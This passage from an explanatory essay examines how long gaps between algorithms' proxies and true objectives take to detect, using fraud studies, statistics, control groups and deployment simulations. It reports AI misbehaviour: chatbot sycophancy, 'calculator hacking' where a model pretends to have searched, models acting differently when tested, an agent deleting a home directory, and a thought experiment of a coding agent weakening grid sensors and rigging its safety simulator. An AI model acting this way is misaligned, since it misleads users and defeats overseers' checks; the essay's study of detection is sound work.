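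A short seller can make a fortune by finding fraud, but few people profit from finding a flawed proxy. Rival developers might, and researchers at one of OpenAI's rivals helped document sycophancy. Fraud also usually involves someone who knows the truth and hides it, whereas the operator of a flawed algorithm may not know about the flaw either. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the ranking change might backfire. Robodebt is the case closest to fraud, because officials concealed its lack of a legal basis.

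The fraud study suggests that requiring people to look for fraud may do more to expose it than protecting those who report it. The study found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had any effect. Over the same period, a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. However, the data end in 2004, so the employee protections had little time to work.

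Newer laws make only limited changes to who can notice a flawed proxy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It might not protect an employee who reports that a chatbot flatters its users too much. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, and detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025. Researchers could in principle use the data to repeat the Twitter audit with a platform's own logs and look back several years. But the Digital Services Act doesn't cover liver allocation or a city's fraud model.

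### The gaps nobody has found

The table includes only gaps that have been discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. About a fifth of large American companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

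Suppose that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's. Then

probability of detection in normal times = share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's former clients caught

If 1% of other companies were caught and 3% of Andersen's former clients, for example, the probability would be one third.

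The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The probability of detection was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors had detected, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two thirds of corporate fraud stays hidden.

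They also checked the assumptions and found that Andersen's clients hadn't shown more signs of fraud than other companies before the collapse. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true probability of detection is even lower. From 2004 to 2006, the two groups' detection rates no longer differed significantly. If the scrutiny had only exposed frauds a little early, fewer should have come to light among Andersen's former clients in those years, so it probably uncovered some that would have stayed hidden. The sample included only 21 frauds detected by auditors, so the first figure is less certain than the others.

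This does not show that two thirds of flawed proxies are hidden too. A similar estimate for algorithms would need an event that exposed many operators to scrutiny for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proxies. The Facebook leak exposed only one company, and an employee who thought its products were harmful chose which documents to copy. A data-access law that applies only to platforms above a certain size might eventually allow a fair comparison.

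Other gaps are missing because they were fixed quickly and privately. A team may notice within a week that a new metric is misleading and replace it, so nobody outside hears of it. Dyck and colleagues had the same problem with frauds that companies stopped early. Leaving out these quick fixes makes lags look too long, while leaving out undiscovered gaps makes them look too short, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

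The sample is also skewed toward famous cases, which leave more evidence. Much of the evidence about Robodebt comes from a Royal Commission, and much of the evidence about Facebook comes from more than a thousand leaked documents. A small agency with an equally bad score might leave only a few complaints. The famous cases probably involve more harm than usual, and perhaps more conflict between the operator and its critics, which could make their corrections unusually slow.

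### Why young systems seem to have short lags

ChatGPT is less than four years old, so none of its faults can have had a longer lag. A fault that takes as long to find as the one in Twitter's ranking couldn't appear in the table until 2029. Comparing chatbots' lags with those of older systems is therefore unfair, even if people find faults in both at the same rate.

Suppose that 100 chatbots come out on the same day, each with a hidden gap, and that detection times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four years. This means that the chance of someone finding a gap in the next month is always the same, however long it has been hidden. After *t* years, the share of gaps found is

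1 − e^(−t/4)

After two years, people have found 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, of the gaps. The average lag of the gaps found is about 11 months, because none can have taken longer than two years to find. Someone who looked only at known cases would think that people find gaps more than four times as fast as they do.

| Years since release | Gaps found | Average lag of the gaps found |
|---|---|---|
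| 1 | 22% | 6 months |
| 2 | 39% | 11 months |
| 4 | 63% | 20 months |
| 8 | 86% | 33 months |
| 16 | 98% | 44 months |

The average lag keeps rising for many years, although nobody is getting worse at finding gaps.

The standard remedy is *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats the undiscovered gaps as *censored cases*, whose lags are at least as long as the time they have been hidden so far. If the lags follow an exponential distribution, the estimated mean lag is the total time that all the gaps have been hidden divided by the number found. The 39 known gaps were hidden for a total of about 36 years and the 61 unknown ones for 122, so the estimate is 158 divided by 39, or about four years, which is the correct mean.

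This calculation doesn't work for the 17 rows in the first table. It needs a list of systems that someone drew up before knowing which were faulty, but these cases became known because somebody found or alleged a fault, so there is no equivalent of the 61. Even with a proper list, some systems without a known gap might have no gap at all, and counting them as undiscovered cases would make the estimate too high.

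An estimate based on a few cases would also be very uncertain. If a random sample of ten known gaps gave an estimate of four years, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.3 to 8.3 years. The real uncertainty would be greater, because the chance of detection changes over time. People were most likely to notice the sycophancy in GPT-4o during the first weekend, when they could still remember the previous version. They might be more likely to notice a slow change after several years, once it had grown large.

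### A dataset of silent failures

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 50 failures of deployed AI systems. Of these, 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts, and Bajaj composed the other 14 from anonymised business cases. The main findings rest on the 36 public cases. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

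In five public incidents, the measurements meant to catch a problem were missing or misleading. These "evaluation failures" are the category closest to a proxy–objective gap. Their median time to detection was 30 days, compared with two hours for infrastructure failures such as overloaded servers.

The median for the five evaluation failures is just the time for the middle one, and a figure of exactly 30 days looks more like an estimate than a measurement. All five were silent, but this follows from how Bajaj defines the category. The figures for all 36 incidents also contradict each other. Bajaj gives a median time to detection of 72 hours, but more than half of the incidents are silent, which the paper defines as discovered weeks or months later, so the median should be at least weeks.

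Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second engineer then independently sorted 20 of the incidents into types of failure and agreed with Bajaj on every one. This check didn't cover whether a failure was silent or how long it lasted, so it doesn't support the 53% or the 720 hours. Bajaj discloses that the second engineer had also written one of the studies the paper builds on.

The public incidents are also skewed towards severe ones, as Bajaj acknowledges, because minor failures seldom reach a court or regulator. And many don't involve a flawed proxy. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In another, an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that didn't exist. Anyone who looks up the decisions or the policy can see these mistakes, whereas a flawed proxy can often be detected only by examining many cases.

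The collection even includes Horizon, ordinary accounting software used by the Post Office in the United Kingdom. Its errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. People relied on its figures for years, far longer than any of the medians in the paper.

The finding that many failures set off no alert is still plausible. No source describes an automatic alert leading to any of the 16 confirmations in the first table. NHS Blood and Transplant and OpenAI were both monitoring their systems, but staff still had to notice that cancer patients were rarely getting organ offers and that users were complaining about flattery.

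## Estimating how soon a new gap could be seen, and how to shorten the wait

Some of the lags in the record were long because nobody was looking. But an operator that looks from the first day still has to wait for evidence, and it can estimate that wait before release:

earliest visible date = delay until the outcome occurs + time to gather enough cases + time to analyse and decide

A hypothetical national health phone line starts using software to decide which callers should see a doctor. Its makers trained it to match nurses' past advice, a proxy for the true objective of keeping callers well. Normally, 2% of callers end up in hospital within four weeks. The phone line randomly assigns half its callers to the software and the rest to nurses. How soon could it tell that the software's advice was causing more callers to end up in hospital?

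### How many people it takes

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

where *n* is the number of people needed in each group, *p* is the usual rate of the outcome and *d* is the smallest worsening the operator wants to detect, both written as proportions. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes/no outcome, which measures how much it varies by chance. The 16 sets how reliable the test is. If the software makes no difference, the test has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway (the "5% level"), and if the software makes things worse by *d*, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it ("80% power"). The exact figure is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

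To detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%, the phone line needs

n ≈ 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002² = 78,400

people in each group. With 10,000 callers a week per group, that takes about 8 weeks. The last callers need another four weeks to show whether they end up in hospital, and staff might take three weeks to analyse the data and decide what to do. The earliest visible date is therefore about 15 weeks after launch.

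| Who gets worse advice, and whom staff check | Worsening in the group checked | People needed per group | Weeks to gather them | Earliest visible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone; staff check everyone | 0.4 points | 19,600 | 2 | Week 9 |
| Everyone; staff check everyone | 0.2 points | 78,400 | 8 | Week 15 |
| Everyone; staff check everyone | 0.1 points | 313,600 | 31 | Week 38 |
| 5% of callers; staff check that 5% | 0.2 points | 78,400 | 157 | Week 164 |
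| 5% of callers; staff check everyone | 0.01 points | 31,360,000 | 3,136 | Week 3,143 |

Detecting a worsening half as large takes four times as many people. A subgroup that makes up 5% of callers has only 500 people a week, so a gap that affects only them takes about three years to show. In the last row, the same people get the same bad advice, but staff look only at the overall rate, which worsens by just a hundredth of a percentage point, so they would need 60 years to see it. Researchers found the gap in the cost-based healthcare software by comparing groups of patients.

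These dates are optimistic. Even in week 15, the phone line's staff have a one in five chance of missing a real worsening of 0.2 points. Raising the power to 90% means replacing the 16 with 21, which adds about two and a half weeks. The formula also assumes that staff chose the outcome in advance and test it once. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes, they will probably get at least one false alarm by chance. Testing the same outcome every Monday also raises the risk of a false alarm well above 5%.

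The calculation also requires a comparison group. If the phone line switches all its callers to the software on the same day, staff can only compare this winter with last winter, and a bad flu season could explain any difference. Allowing three weeks to decide is optimistic for most operators, given that Facebook took at least 18 months to act on users' complaints about the 2018 ranking.

### When waiting doesn't help

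If nobody records the outcome, the number of usable cases per week is zero and the gap never becomes visible. A chatbot's operator doesn't normally find out whether a user who quit his job on the chatbot's advice regretted it. Rotterdam learned whether someone's benefits were lawful only if it investigated that person. The A/B tests that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o passed measured whether people liked it, so testing it on ten times as many people would only have made that measurement more precise.

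The operator then has to start recording the outcome, at least for a random sample. If the phone line's operator had no access to hospital records but could ring 2,000 callers a week from each group, it would take about 39 weeks to collect the 78,400 answers it needed per group.

Some outcomes, such as the 40 years of life a young liver patient might gain, come too late to be useful. An operator can watch an earlier sign instead, but that sign is also a proxy, and someone has to check that it still predicts the outcome.

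### Effects that take months to build up

The formula treats the worsening as a fixed quantity, but users can take months to change their habits. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications. It kept only the most relevant ones, such as those it expected users to rate five out of five. These users used Facebook less at first. The team suspected that happier users would eventually come back more often, so it left the experiment running for a year. Usage crept back up, and by the end they were using Facebook more than people who got the normal number of notifications. If the experiment had ended after two weeks, the results would have led Facebook to keep sending the extra notifications.

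Sending more notifications therefore raised short-term usage but reduced both satisfaction and long-term usage. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases. It is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Time spent fell | Higher than the comparison group after a year |
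| Facebook removed some quality checks from the ranking for a random group | Activity up after a month (posts seen rose by about 0.4%) | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than the comparison group after three months |

Bing deliberately ran a version of the bug that had raised its query count. Given worse search results, people first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

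Most of the workshop's participants thought reversals like these were rare, and that the public literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. Netflix looked at 200 A/B tests and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft reported finding no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

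This is good evidence about typical product changes, but changes based on flawed proxies may not be typical. The participants said that reversals were more likely when a change affected content quality, got more money from a game's players, or altered prices. The first two kinds of change can easily benefit an operator in the short run at its users' expense. Two months is also too short to reveal effects like those of Facebook's notifications. And these comparisons test whether early usage predicts later usage or revenue, which are themselves proxies for value to the user.

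An effect can also keep its direction but change in size. Participants from social media companies said that when a ranking change affects how many people visit each day, the effect takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it grows steadily towards that size, only about 27% of it appears during a two-week test. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the test needs about 13 times as many people as it would if the whole effect appeared at once. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, although at least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

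### Systems that change the outcomes used to judge them

Flaws in clinical software also take longer to detect if doctors act on its predictions. A hospital might use software to predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home, and offer follow-up appointments to those at high risk. If the appointments work, some of these patients stay well and the software appears to have been wrong about them. Researchers call it *performativity* when a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

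The example below follows 100 patients the software flags as high risk and assumes that a follow-up appointment prevents 60% of returns to hospital.

| | Would return without a follow-up | Get a follow-up | Actually return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Year 2, same software, doctors trust it less | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Year 2, worse software, doctors trust it less | 30 | 50 | 21 |

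Only the doctors changed in the second row, but someone who looked only at the last column would think the software had improved. The third row is more worrying. The software has become much less accurate, but the number of flagged patients who return is only one higher than in the first year, so nobody would see a reason to investigate.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that the simple remedy of judging the software only on patients who got no follow-up hardly tests its high-risk predictions, because the software considered most of those patients low risk. Ignoring this problem can significantly delay detection. The problem also gets worse as the software improves, because doctors then leave even fewer high-risk patients untreated.

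*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to compare ways to monitor software of this kind. In each simulation, the risk of returning to hospital suddenly rose after the first 500 patients, sometimes for everyone and sometimes for a subgroup. Each method added up the software's errors as patients came in and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit. The researchers set the limits so that each method should have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

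A method that ignored the doctors' actions was the fastest when the risk rose for everyone, because those actions had already made the software look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other simulations. Among the methods that accounted for the doctors' actions, the fastest checked whether the software's risk estimates were too extreme for any group of patients. Checking average accuracy took longer, although it is easier to explain to a hospital board.

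Partly randomising which patients got a follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients who had a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because randomising left fewer patients without one.

These are simulations, so real hospitals might get different results. The methods also detect software that predicts its label badly, but software often predicts a flawed proxy well, and none of the methods would test whether cost is a good measure of need.

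### Long-running control groups

An operator can keep a small control group of users on an older or simpler version for years. When nearly everyone else serves as the comparison, the control group needs only about half the usual number of people. Detecting the phone line's 0.2-point worsening would take a control group of 39,200, or 784,000 to detect it in a subgroup that makes up 5% of users.

Twitter had a group like this. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), it kept some users on a chronological timeline from 2016, and a 2022 study reported that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. By the time university researchers confirmed the gap in Twitter's ranking in 2023, the company had kept a suitable comparison group for about seven years. It could have asked users with each kind of timeline whether they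 wanted to see the tweets in it. Counting the tweets they saw would only have shown that the ranking held people's attention.

A control group doesn't make slow effects appear sooner. Facebook still had to wait for the effect of removing its quality checks to reverse. But once an effect appears, the evidence is there, and nobody has to reconstruct what the service used to be like. Control groups also miss most of a ranking's effect on the people who write posts, such as the Polish campaigners.

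### Asking users

A survey can replace an outcome that takes months to observe with one that takes seconds. If half of users normally say that a post was worth their time, detecting a two-percentage-point fall takes about 10,000 answers per group, which a large platform could collect in days.

Survey questions about a particular post are more useful than questions about general attitudes, such as satisfaction or well-being. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes rarely shift those attitudes enough for a typical experiment to detect. In 2020, Facebook's analysts found that the posts with the widest reach were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't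 like the content".

Surveys also reach a random sample of people, while thumbs-up ratings come mostly from users who are inclined to give them. But few users see any given question, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the 2024 paper were already doing this. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation.

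Once a platform ranks posts by predicted survey answers, those answers become another proxy, and the ranking may start to favour posts that people merely say are worth their time. To have an independent check, the operator needs to keep some survey questions out of the ranking.

### Pooling people's reports

Robodebt recipients could show that their own debts were wrong, but each had only one case. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine individual reports as they arrive. Its test checks whether a group makes up a much larger share of the reports than of the people who use the system.

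Suppose people under 25 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants, and the test raises an alarm if it concludes that their share of complaints is at least 1.75 times that. The complaints might mean that the bank treats them badly, or just that they complain more readily. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average applicant to report a given amount of harm, their real rate of harm is at least

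1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

times the average. If they could be twice as likely to report it, the lower limit falls to 0.875 and the alarm proves nothing. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about reporting that the reports themselves can't confirm.

The test is *sequential*, so the administrator can check it after every report. An ordinary test repeated often enough will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. A sequential test uses a stricter standard, which keeps the chance of ever raising one below a fixed limit, such as 5%. Dai and colleagues also correct for testing many groups at once. They tried the method on reports of vaccine side effects and on mortgage decisions, where earlier research had established which groups fared worse. It identified those groups with a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

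This would suit a gap like the one in the transplant score, which affected younger patients most. It would be less useful for a fault that affects everyone equally, because each group's share of the reports would stay the same. And people who don't realise anything is wrong won't report it, whether they are patients with low scores or users flattered by a chatbot.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue for official reporting systems of this kind for AI. They note that sycophancy was unusually easy to publicise because it affected everyone and its examples were funny or alarming. Many serious faults affect few people and would make uninteresting posts. They know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that collects individual reports, combines them and acts on the patterns. The closest model is the American system for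 reporting vaccine side effects, which regulators use to decide what to investigate.

### Mining public complaints

Until such systems exist, researchers can look for complaints that people have already posted. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI and sort them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Some posts described AI agents acting without permission or creating security risks, and one user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Posts of this kind rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released tools that could act on a user's behalf.

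The researchers checked 100 posts by hand, 50 that the model had kept and 50 that it had discarded. Of the kept posts, 70% were about harm from AI, so around 170,000 of the 575,000 posts the model kept overall may not be. The researchers report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts in this sample, which implies that one of the 50 discarded posts was relevant. That percentage is too high for the full collection, where the model discarded far more posts than it kept. If one in 50 of all the discarded posts was relevant, the model missed up to about 100,000 relevant posts and found only around 80% of them. This estimate is very rough because it is based on one post.

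An early-warning system can still work despite errors like these if they stay constant, because a sudden rise would stand out. Deciding which rises matter is harder, since ordinary frustration appears in 45% of the posts and the researchers consider much of it routine. Complaints work well for detecting deleted files but poorly for detecting a chatbot that agrees too much. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male and American than the public.

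### Replaying old conversations

An operator could avoid the wait altogether if it could observe how a new model would behave with real users before releasing it. OpenAI researchers describe a way to approximate this (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It works in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
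2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Use another model as a grader to count how often each known kind appears.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The replies can reveal new problems that nobody thought to look for. They also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it detects a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of the conventional tests.

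The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It forecast how often the last three would misbehave, in up to 20 categories such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the real conversations it would use to check them.

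For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 84% of the time about whether bad behaviour would rise or fall. In the categories that OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts also covered, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, and the prompts were right in 7. Most of the simulation's estimates of how often a behaviour would occur were within two to five times the real rate.

However, the simulation failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but their average error was slightly larger. They were more useful for large changes, and were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that had them. Operators would care most about large changes, but they can't know beforehand where they will occur.

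The category closest to the problem with GPT-4o covers replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. GPT-5.2 produced 12.6 of these per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a slight fall to 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 32.1.

The method is also likely to miss rare faults. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The method generates a single reply to each conversation, so it can't show how a user would change over weeks of flattery. Old conversations also don't contain the requests people will make once a new model can do new things.

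Outsiders can try a weaker version without the operator's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, which is only moderately better than guessing.

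### Calculator hacking

The study found only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT during this period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as though it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as reward hacking, but they don't identify the reward that caused it. The answer may well be right, so users have little reason to complain.

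OpenAI seems to have discovered the behaviour after release. The researchers say their audit would have caught it beforehand, but they ran that audit in retrospect and don't say when anyone first noticed the problem. GPT-5.1 was in use by 12 November 2025, and calculator hacking was one of the 20 categories in the forecasts the team registered on 6 March 2026. The detection lag was therefore under four months.

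OpenAI's models were still doing it after that, at a rate of 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. The simulation had predicted 1.7 for GPT-5.4, which was its largest error for that model. The researchers mainly blame differences between the simulated and real environments, and think better engineering could remove many of their largest errors. As it stood, the method could have warned OpenAI about the habit in GPT-5.1, but it would also have suggested that the habit had almost disappeared in GPT-5.4.

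## Deciding how far to rely on correction after release

An operator can release a system with an imperfect proxy and plan to fix whatever goes wrong. For this plan to work, five conditions have to hold:

1. The gap leaves evidence.
2. Someone with access to the evidence and a motive to look at it does so.
3. The operator acts on what they find.
4. The harm done in the meantime is bearable and repairable.
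5. The fix removes the cause and not only the symptom.

An operator that is 80% sure of each of the five conditions would be only 33% sure that all of them hold if the conditions were independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They probably aren't, since an operator that looks for faults is also more likely to fix them. Even so, the plan can't be more likely to work than its least likely condition is to hold.

### How the conditions fared in practice

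The 2020 exam grades left plenty of evidence, much more than the cases of untreated sepsis did. Every case in the record left some evidence, because nobody would have found a gap that left none.

Having the evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at it. ETS compared its human and machine scores by group, but Rotterdam's staff never used their own script for checking bias.

OpenAI started to undo its GPT-4o update on the day its staff could see it had gone wrong. Robodebt continued for at least 35 months after people had shown they didn't owe the money. OpenAI could restore an old model cheaply, while ending Robodebt meant giving up savings the government had counted on. Facebook also turned down a broader fix to its ranking that might have reduced engagement.

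Ofqual could repair much of the damage within days. But once a liver has gone to one patient, nobody can offer it to another, and a better score won't help someone who became too ill while waiting. Robodebt's harm was partly reversible, because repaying the money couldn't undo years of worry.

Epic seems to have removed much of the original flaw's cause in its second sepsis model. ETS's filter for nonsense essays left the reward for long words in place. OpenAI removed the reward behind the goblins, but the goblins returned in GPT-5.5.

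The exam grading case comes closest to meeting all five conditions, although the correction left some grades too high. OpenAI acted just as fast on GPT-4o, but it went back to a version that was also sycophantic.

### Calculating the exposure

The harm done before a correction is roughly

exposure = people affected per day × harm per person × days until correction + harm that nobody can undo

The last term includes any harm from faults that have passed into later models. The table compares two invented faults. One makes a popular chatbot give slightly worse advice for four days, and the other sends false bills to benefit claimants for about four years.

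| | Chatbot | Benefit bills |
|---|---|---|
| People affected per day | 100 million | 100 |
| Average harm per person | $0.01 | $2,000 |
| Days until correction | 4 | 1,500 |
| Repairable harm | $4 million | $300 million |
| Chance of lasting harm, per person per day affected | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| People with lasting harm | 40 | 15 |

All the inputs are illustrative, though $2,000 is close to the average that Robodebt recovered per person. The false bills do 75 times as much repairable harm as the chatbot while reaching a millionth as many people a day. But the chatbot does lasting harm to more people, because even a very rare reaction affects many people when 100 million are exposed. A single total would hide this difference, so it helps to count the two kinds of harm separately.

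In this calculation, most of the harm comes after the fault is proven. If claimants prove on day 500 that the bills are wrong, the fault has already done $100 million of repairable harm, and it does another $200 million in the 1,000 days the operator takes to act. Finding the fault on the first day would save only a third of the total if the operator still took that long.

The formula assumes that a fault does the same harm every day, which is reasonable for a fixed rule. When a team keeps tuning a product towards a flawed proxy, the daily harm may start near zero and grow. If it grows by the same amount each day, doubling the time to correction quadruples the total harm.

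### The case for gradual release

Developers such as OpenAI defend *iterative deployment*, the policy of releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. They argue that some faults appear only in real use, because users ask things that testers never thought of. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how a model goes from isolated research environments to the company's employees and then to the public, and must pass a safety review before each move.

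The GPT-4o update partly supports the argument because its fault became obvious only after release, though some testers had doubts beforehand. Simulated conversations might also have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking in advance. So operators discover some faults in real use that they could have found earlier.

Gradual release also limits how many people a fault reaches. The phone-line software in the previous section sends an extra 0.2% of callers to hospital. Staff need 78,400 callers in each group to detect this, however fast they collect them. They then need another seven weeks to observe the last outcomes and make a decision. The software keeps advising new callers during those weeks, but a gradual release reduces their number.

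| Callers given to the software per week | Weeks until a decision | Callers advised by then | Extra hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85 | 85,400 | 171 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 148,400 | 297 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 778,400 | 1,557 |

The fastest release does about nine times as much harm as the slowest, and almost all of that harm occurs while staff are waiting. The slowest release takes more than a year and a half to reach a decision, which would be a real drawback if the software turned out to be better than the nurses. Even the slowest release sends 171 people to hospital, so releasing a system slowly does not remove the need to rule out a serious fault beforehand.

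### Why a fixed proxy can eventually do harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical argument against leaving a proxy unchanged. In the model, people care about several qualities of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so a system that keeps increasing the proxy eventually has to take resources from the qualities the proxy omits.

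One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. None of the four can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
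|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, but the last small gain leaves people worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a worse outcome can occur under broader conditions. Optimising any fixed proxy eventually brings the total value below any given level if the neglected qualities can fall far enough, and if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

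The proof assumes that the system never stops optimising and that nobody changes the proxy. Real operators do change their proxies, and the same paper shows that this can help. Suppose someone regularly updates the proxy to include the qualities that matter most at that moment. The total value then keeps rising as long as

speed of change × time between updates ≤ distance over which the current proxy is reliable

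until the qualities in the proxy matter no more than the ones outside it. A system that changes the world twice as fast needs an update twice as often.

This is good theoretical support for correction, but its assumptions are demanding. The system must not waste resources or interfere with the updates, and the person updating the proxy must see the full state of the world each time. Most operators in the record could not see this, which is why the flaws in their proxies stayed hidden. If the system can waste resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once.

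### Sudden changes

Regular updates work best if the gap between the proxy and the true goal grows smoothly. In 2022, Pan and colleagues saw abrupt collapses as models became stronger, so a proxy that worked well with a weaker model may fail with a stronger one. However, their evidence came from small simulated agents, and Gao and colleagues found the same year that the gap grew smoothly in language models.

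More recent evidence is also mixed. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, some models began to exploit planted weaknesses at very different points in training, and others never did. Replies encouraging unhealthy dependence unexpectedly became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This increase shows that an operator can't safely assume a new version will behave like the last one, but it isn't evidence that stronger optimisation caused the change.

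### Faults that nobody can list in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that developers can usually patch a fault once they have identified it, and that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless. They worry about very capable systems, which may have too many possible faults to list and whose first fault could be a disaster.

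In one thought experiment, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when sensors detect a problem and shut down part of the grid to protect it, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive. It also changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Both parts of the proxy look fine until there is a catastrophic blackout.

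Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective has to contain:

bits of information ≥ D / p

Here *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lowest acceptable performance and roughly what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal, with both treated as probabilities. The limit is high when *p* is small, because the designer has to specify many safe outcomes in case the preferred ones are impossible.

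Suppose the acceptable level is 0.5, an arbitrary goal achieves 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a developer could easily supply. But the researchers suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how worrying the theorem is in practice.

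The main version also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, although people and trained models do generalise between similar outcomes. A second version allows for this within groups of outcomes but not between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the limit would still be very high.

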